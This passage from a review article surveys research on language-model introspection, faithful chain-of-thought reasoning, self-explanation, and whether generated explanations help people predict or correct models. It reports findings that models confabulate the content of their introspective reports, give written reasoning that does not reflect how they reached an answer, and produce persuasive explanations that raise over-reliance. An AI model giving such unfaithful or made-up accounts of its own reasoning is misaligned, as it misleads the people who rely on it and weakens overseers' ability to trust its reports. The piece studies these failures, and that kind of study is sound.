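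Opus 4.1 still usually failed to identify the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept. Lindsey warns that when the model adds that the thought felt intense or intrusive, it may be making that up.

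In another experiment, closer to an everyday request for an explanation, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases and only the activations differed, so this is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a model has no access to its earlier computation. It also shows that a model's claim to have intended something can match its internal state even when somebody else planted that state.

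### What the model detects

Lindsey's result raised the question of what a model detects when it reports an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither reported an injection when there was none. Both were much worse at naming the injected concept, with success rates of at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

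Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and almost three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". If it had partly recognized the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, then make up the content. They compare this to an influential theory that people notice something about their own thinking and invent the details.

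Injections can also make models agree with all kinds of false statements. At many layers, Qwen reported an injected thought in *another* model as readily as one of its own. At one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detected some of them. Small models seem to lack this ability. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the entire effect in the small models it tested.

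Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also object that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model detected. To separate the two, they added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept but nobody altered its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention, they could not reliably tell the first two apart.

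The test did not include Claude, because outsiders cannot inject anything into Claude's activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel conclude only that nobody has established that language models can introspect, not that they can't. They also point out that correct reports alone could never establish it. A few lines of code could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded some size, and the reports would be accurate, but few people would call this introspection.

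*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injected concept vectors. By default, certain internal features push the model towards answering "no" when asked whether it detects an injection. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of injected vector and switch off the features that favour "no", which allows the model to answer "yes". Largely separate mechanisms in later layers name the concept. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying it, and it suggests something more complicated than a size threshold. It remains unclear whether the mechanism represents the model's own state or only responds to an anomaly.

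Macar and colleagues also found that the ability comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, false claims nearly disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, while some true detections remained. Training the model to imitate good answers did not have this effect.

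The same later training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that open models' internal probabilities can reveal an injection even when the models deny it. But accuracy depends heavily on wording. A document about introspection made one Qwen model more accurate, while a similar document cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

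The ability to detect tampering with an internal state is of modest use for interpretability. A model that reported tampering reliably would be useful even if it couldn't identify what had been changed. But a refused loan applicant wants to know which facts about them led to the refusal, and models are much worse at identifying the content of an internal state than at detecting that something is wrong.

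### Whether larger models explain themselves better

The best-known evidence that size makes self-explanation worse comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They altered a model's chain of thought, for example by adding a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. On most of their tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning by this standard.

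*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) challenged their measure of faithfulness, which rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. A weak model that nearly always picks option (A) gives the same answer with or without its reasoning, so the measure makes it look unfaithful. After a correction for such preferences, the weak models no longer scored badly. The paper suggests that large models may already know more of the answers. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't need written steps, and altering the steps won't change their answer. The unchanged answer shows that the steps were unnecessary, but not that they misdescribe how the model computes.

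A newer paper, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), reports the opposite trend, in which larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of later training. Both results could be right, since Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

Size makes little difference in the hint test. Young found that the number of parameters a model uses per token accounted for only 7% of the variation in faithfulness among his dozen models, though a sample that small can't rule out a moderate effect. Two models of the same size can differ as much as a small one and a large one. OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model acknowledged hints 81.0% of the time, compared with 56.9% for its 7-billion-parameter model and 56.3% for QwQ-32B, which also has 32 billion parameters.

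The strongest evidence that size helps comes from counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the model's answer. For example, a bank's model might generate the explanation that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's debts had been 40% of income instead of 60%. Anyone can test whether such an explanation is faithful by making the change and running the model again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of 11.9 percentage points in faithfulness. In a second analysis, which unlike the first cannot predict rates above 100%, each doubling of size also doubled the odds of a faithful explanation. At that rate, if half of a model's explanations are faithful, 67% would be faithful for a model twice its size and 80% for one four times its size.

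This is a large effect, but it may not come from better self-knowledge. A model can turn a positive film review into a negative one using only general knowledge of which words sound negative. Larger models are better at this, and their edits would probably change another model's classification too. To test whether larger models have better self-knowledge, researchers would have to compare each model's explanations of its own behavior with explanations of that behavior from another equally capable model.

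*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a more limited benefit from size. Weak models gave weak explanations, but past a modest level of ability, size no longer predicted how much an explanation helped. Making models reason harder helped little. The paper also lists earlier studies that found positive, mixed and negative effects of size.

In Lindsey's concept injection experiments, the most capable models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* quotes an IBM researcher who suggests that richer internal representations make anomalies easier to detect. But among the other Claude models in the study, performance did not correlate strongly with capability. Versions of the same models trained to avoid refusals also behaved quite differently. These experiments predate the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so they do not cover newer models.

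The evidence suggests that models need to reach a minimum size to explain themselves usefully, more than it suggests that their explanations improve steadily with size. Above that minimum, training seems to matter at least as much as size. Developers may therefore be able to improve self-explanations by changing the training, without making the model smaller.

### Training models to report accurately

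To train a model to describe itself correctly, developers need to know the correct description. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) approximates that description by identifying a word in the input that strongly influences the model's answer, then trains the model to give that word as its explanation. The paper claims only that these explanations are more faithful than the model's own, not that they are fully faithful.

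Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations. Adding it raised the model's detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points, even for concepts left out of training, without increasing false claims. This could mean that the model already had an ability it rarely used. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel warn that training on such a task may teach a model a trick for that task instead of revealing a general capacity.

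Another approach is to give a model preferences that nobody could guess. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters with randomly generated preferences. The training covered only the decisions, not descriptions of them. Suppose one character cares a lot about a flat's ceiling height and hardly at all about its rent. Common sense would suggest the reverse, so a model that reports these preferences correctly must have learned something about how it makes the character's decisions.

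Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the random preferences faithfully. The models with four and eight billion parameters made good decisions, but their faithfulness scores were negative, so the preferences they described tended to be the opposite of the ones they acted on.

The 32-billion-parameter model also learned to make decisions before it learned to report faithfully. In one run, after 1,000 training steps, it scored 0.82 for its decisions but only about 0.25 for the faithfulness of its reports. By step 3,000, its decision score had risen to 0.92 and its faithfulness score to 0.83.

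This is some of the best evidence that a model can give a true account of itself that could not be guessed from common sense. But the model may be drawing on stored knowledge of its habits rather than observing a decision as it happens, a possibility that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raise about similar work. Such an account might be enough for a bank that wants to know how the model treats debts in general. An applicant asking about one refusal would need more, because a model can depart from its habits in a particular case.

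The experiment also shows that good performance is little evidence of self-knowledge. After 1,000 steps, the model already decided well and could describe its preferences, but the descriptions barely matched its choices. The researchers could detect the mismatch only because they had chosen the preferences themselves. Nobody has a list of the preferences that a model picks up in ordinary training, so its descriptions of those can't be checked this way.

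## Whether generated explanations help people understand

An explanation can be true without helping anyone understand. For example, a bank could correctly tell an applicant that its network refused the loan because the last layer's activations favoured the word "refuse", but the applicant would learn nothing from this. False explanations can also leave people confident that they understand. Researchers therefore have to compare what people can do with and without an explanation to find out whether it helps.

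Studies of generated explanations usually test whether people can predict what the model will do with new inputs, notice when its answer is wrong, or make better decisions using its advice. Prediction is the most direct test of whether someone understands the model. Better decisions matter more in practice, but people can make them without understanding the model. For example, a clear explanation of a logic puzzle may help someone solve the puzzle while teaching them nothing about the model that wrote the explanation.

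### Inferring a model's other answers

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a model's explanation helps people predict its answers to related questions, using a method called *counterfactual simulatability*. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and that people there don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it answered no. The explanation was sensible, but it gave a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

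To measure this, a language model first writes new questions related to the explanation, ten for each explanation in the main test. People then read the explanation and infer what the model would answer to each one. If the explanation doesn't imply an answer, the question drops out. People have to stick to the explanation even if it is absurd, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. Finally, the researchers put the questions to the model and compute

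$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inferences that match the model's answer}}{\text{all inferences}}$$

Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan and explains that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed half of their yearly income. The researchers invent 14 more applicants. Four have debts below that limit, so the explanation doesn't settle their cases. A reader infers "refuse" for the other ten, but the model refuses only six of them, so the explanation's precision is 0.6.

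Six out of ten is a poor score for an explanation that claims to cover "anyone", and the reader may have learned nothing from it. If the model refuses 60% of all applicants regardless of their debts, someone who had never read the explanation could guess "refuse" every time and expect the same score. Ten inferences are also very few. A person tossing a coin for each applicant would get six or more right about 38% of the time, so researchers average over many explanations.

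On yes/no questions that require several facts, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. They considered this low, since guessing would give 50%. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. The test could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to argue for the answer it had rejected.

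People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Plausibility and precision had a correlation of only about 0.02, so convincing explanations led to correct predictions hardly more often than unconvincing ones. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't account for the result. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not help them predict its behaviour.

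### With an explanation and without

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added this comparison. Its 28 volunteers read GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

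Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest and acknowledge that their study was too small to measure small effects well. The gain could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, so the explanations mostly made people surer of predictions that were wrong more than a third of the time.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer could apply this directly to a new question about guaranteed lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

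The explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. In the same study, they raised a weaker model's accuracy at predicting the answers by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The comparison is rough because these averages cover more explanations than the volunteers read. Even on the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same yes/no prediction as they did only about 60% of the time. This poor match matters because most of the newer tests use language models in place of people.

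Those tests also gave conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations helped language models predict other models' answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found that ordinary explanations from two target models did not help them. After the targets were trained, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, which are probably harder to explain than ordinary answers but are also what people most need explained.

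Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer texts. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary, so they broke each explanation into small claims, such as that a summary should include the key event, and checked whether summaries of new articles matched them. Precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The news figures are less impressive because most people would expect a summary to include the key event without being told. The medical figures are uncertain because the language model that broke up the medical explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time.

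Researchers have also begun to use prediction as a training target. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) has a language model predict another model's answers from that model's reasoning. The instructions tell the predictor not to assume that the other model answers correctly, which should discourage it from ignoring the reasoning and solving the question itself. Such training could make explanations more informative, but given Hong and Roth's results, researchers would still have to check that the explanations help people as well as the predictor.

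### Better and worse decisions

A person who receives advice from a model can mistakenly reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. Researchers call the second mistake over-reliance. An explanation that makes people follow the model more often will reduce the first mistake and increase the second, unless it also helps them tell good advice from bad.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. All but a quarter of the participants also saw GPT-4o's explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive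 style.

None of the explanations significantly affected accuracy, but people who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the predictions. A later, exploratory analysis suggests that this didn't improve accuracy because people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and don't expect the newer ones to produce a very different pattern.

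Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. The four groups of 20 students differed in what came with the answers.

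| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Followed when right | Corrected when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Since 60% of the answers were right, overall accuracy is 0.6 times the first percentage plus 0.4 times the second. For ChatGPT-5's explanations this gives

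$$0.6 \times 89.2 + 0.4 \times 47.5 \approx 72.5$$

The explanations therefore added 24 percentage points compared with the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from people following more of the right answers, and 8 from people correcting more of the wrong ones. This is evidence that an explanation can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

Still, the students who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers did rather badly, given that they would have scored 60% by copying them every time. Even the group that saw its explanations left more than half of ChatGPT-5's wrong answers uncorrected. The groups were small, and all the students had backgrounds in science or engineering.

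Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. Among 100 participants, seeing a model's answer greatly raised accuracy, but adding a written explanation did not raise it significantly further. In a separate study, 27 people saw the answer first and then either a written explanation or a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but did not raise their confidence. After the explanation, their confidence rose, while their accuracy was 48.8%.

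Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also in words, while people have to translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. That can't be the whole reason, because the explanations about students and incomes were also easy to read. I think it also matters whether people can check the reasoning. An LSAT question contains everything needed to find a flaw in an argument, but a table of facts about a student isn't enough to tell whether the student passed. A loan decision is more like predicting whether a student passed, since nobody can tell from the application alone whether the applicant will repay.

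The LSAT result also provides little evidence about whether the students understood ChatGPT-5. The model's explanations were about the questions, so the students could benefit from them as they would from a textbook.

### Smooth prose and the illusion of understanding

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, criticize a popular way of combining language models with older explanation tools. A tool such as SHAP scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, and a language model turns the scores into a readable paragraph. Geng and colleagues recommend that banks use a similar method.

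The objection to a generated paragraph is that readers only have to agree with it, whereas with a chart they have to work out what it shows and decide whether it supports the prediction. The language model also usually has instructions to write simply and naturally, so it may leave out doubts and inconsistencies. If SHAP ranks an applicant's debts highest and LIME ranks her income highest, a paragraph that mentions only her debts hides the disagreement. Readers may wrongly think they understand the model because the paragraph is easy to follow.

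Suh and colleagues cite a ten-person study by Crisan and colleagues, in which generated summaries made explanations sound more plausible without making them more transparent. Some participants accepted the summaries at face value, while others dismissed those that conflicted with their existing beliefs. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) provides better evidence. In this study, 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing a model's prediction. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard, and others could get them in conversation. Compared with the dashboard, conversation improved understanding to a limited extent and increased trust. Both groups relied too much on the model's predictions, and using a language model to run the conversation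 made this worse.

He and colleagues suspect that the over-reliance comes from an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. They inferred this cause from the pattern of results, so it is less certain than the over-reliance itself.

Turning numbers into prose sometimes gives people real understanding rather than an illusion of it. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which, on an objective test, people tended to understand a model's reasoning much better from generated stories than from raw SHAP output. The stories did not change how often people agreed with the model. So people may learn about a model from prose without using that knowledge to judge its advice.

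### A model that argues back

Suh and colleagues want language models to act as devil's advocates that challenge explanations rather than smooth them over. They suggest prompting the model to point out when two methods disagree, when a small change to the input would flip the prediction, or when a method's assumptions may not hold. For example, an ordinary tool might report that a loan applicant would have been approved with $5,000 more in salary. The devil's advocate would look for other changes with the same effect and ask whether the bank's model depends too heavily on a feature linked to demographic bias.

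Suh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these prompts. The nearest evidence they cite is a study by Chiang and colleagues, in which people making decisions in groups found a language model useful as a devil's advocate. Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think harder about a model's answer helped them when the answer was wrong. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to avoid them.

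A devil's advocate that objects equally to every prediction doesn't help people tell which predictions are wrong, so it might reduce over-reliance only by making them reject good advice as well. In the LSAT experiment, students who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers already failed to follow more than a third of the correct ones, and it isn't clear that more doubt would have helped them. The objections also come from a language model, which can invent a flaw as easily as a justification. A fair test would have to count both the wrong predictions that people catch and the correct ones they abandon.

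### Evidence, uncertainty and questions

Defenders of generated explanations can reply that a single block of text arguing for one answer is a poor use of a language model, and that a better explanation would link to evidence, indicate uncertainty and let people ask questions. The studies support some parts of this reply better than others.

Showing people evidence is the best-supported approach. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions of fact and mathematics. ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong in 13 of the first 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of them. Over the whole study, participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of these cases they had checked its sources. One participant noticed from a source that ChatGPT had given the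 wrong size for a Go board. In the paper's larger, controlled experiment, people also relied less on wrong answers that came with sources.

People can look up the size of a Go board on a web page, but to find out why a bank's network refused a particular loan, they have to change the application and run the network again. A study by He and colleagues gave participants a tool for doing this, and the participants still relied on the model too much.

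The results on uncertainty are mixed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on language models and statements of uncertainty reduced it. Relying less on a model is an improvement only if the answers people reject are wrong. Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone. In the LSAT experiment, however, showing ChatGPT-5's probabilities brought no improvement, perhaps because it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A model could also explain why it is uncertain, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes from the usual explanation that supports a verdict.

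The evidence is weakest for inviting users to ask questions. When the 16 ChatGPT users repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, they gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The conversations in the loan study increased over-reliance. Neither study tested Kim and colleagues' agentic interpretability, in which the model would adapt its explanations to what the user knows.

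Questions did help one participant, who noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, checked individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. An explanation without the contradiction would not have given them that reason to ask.
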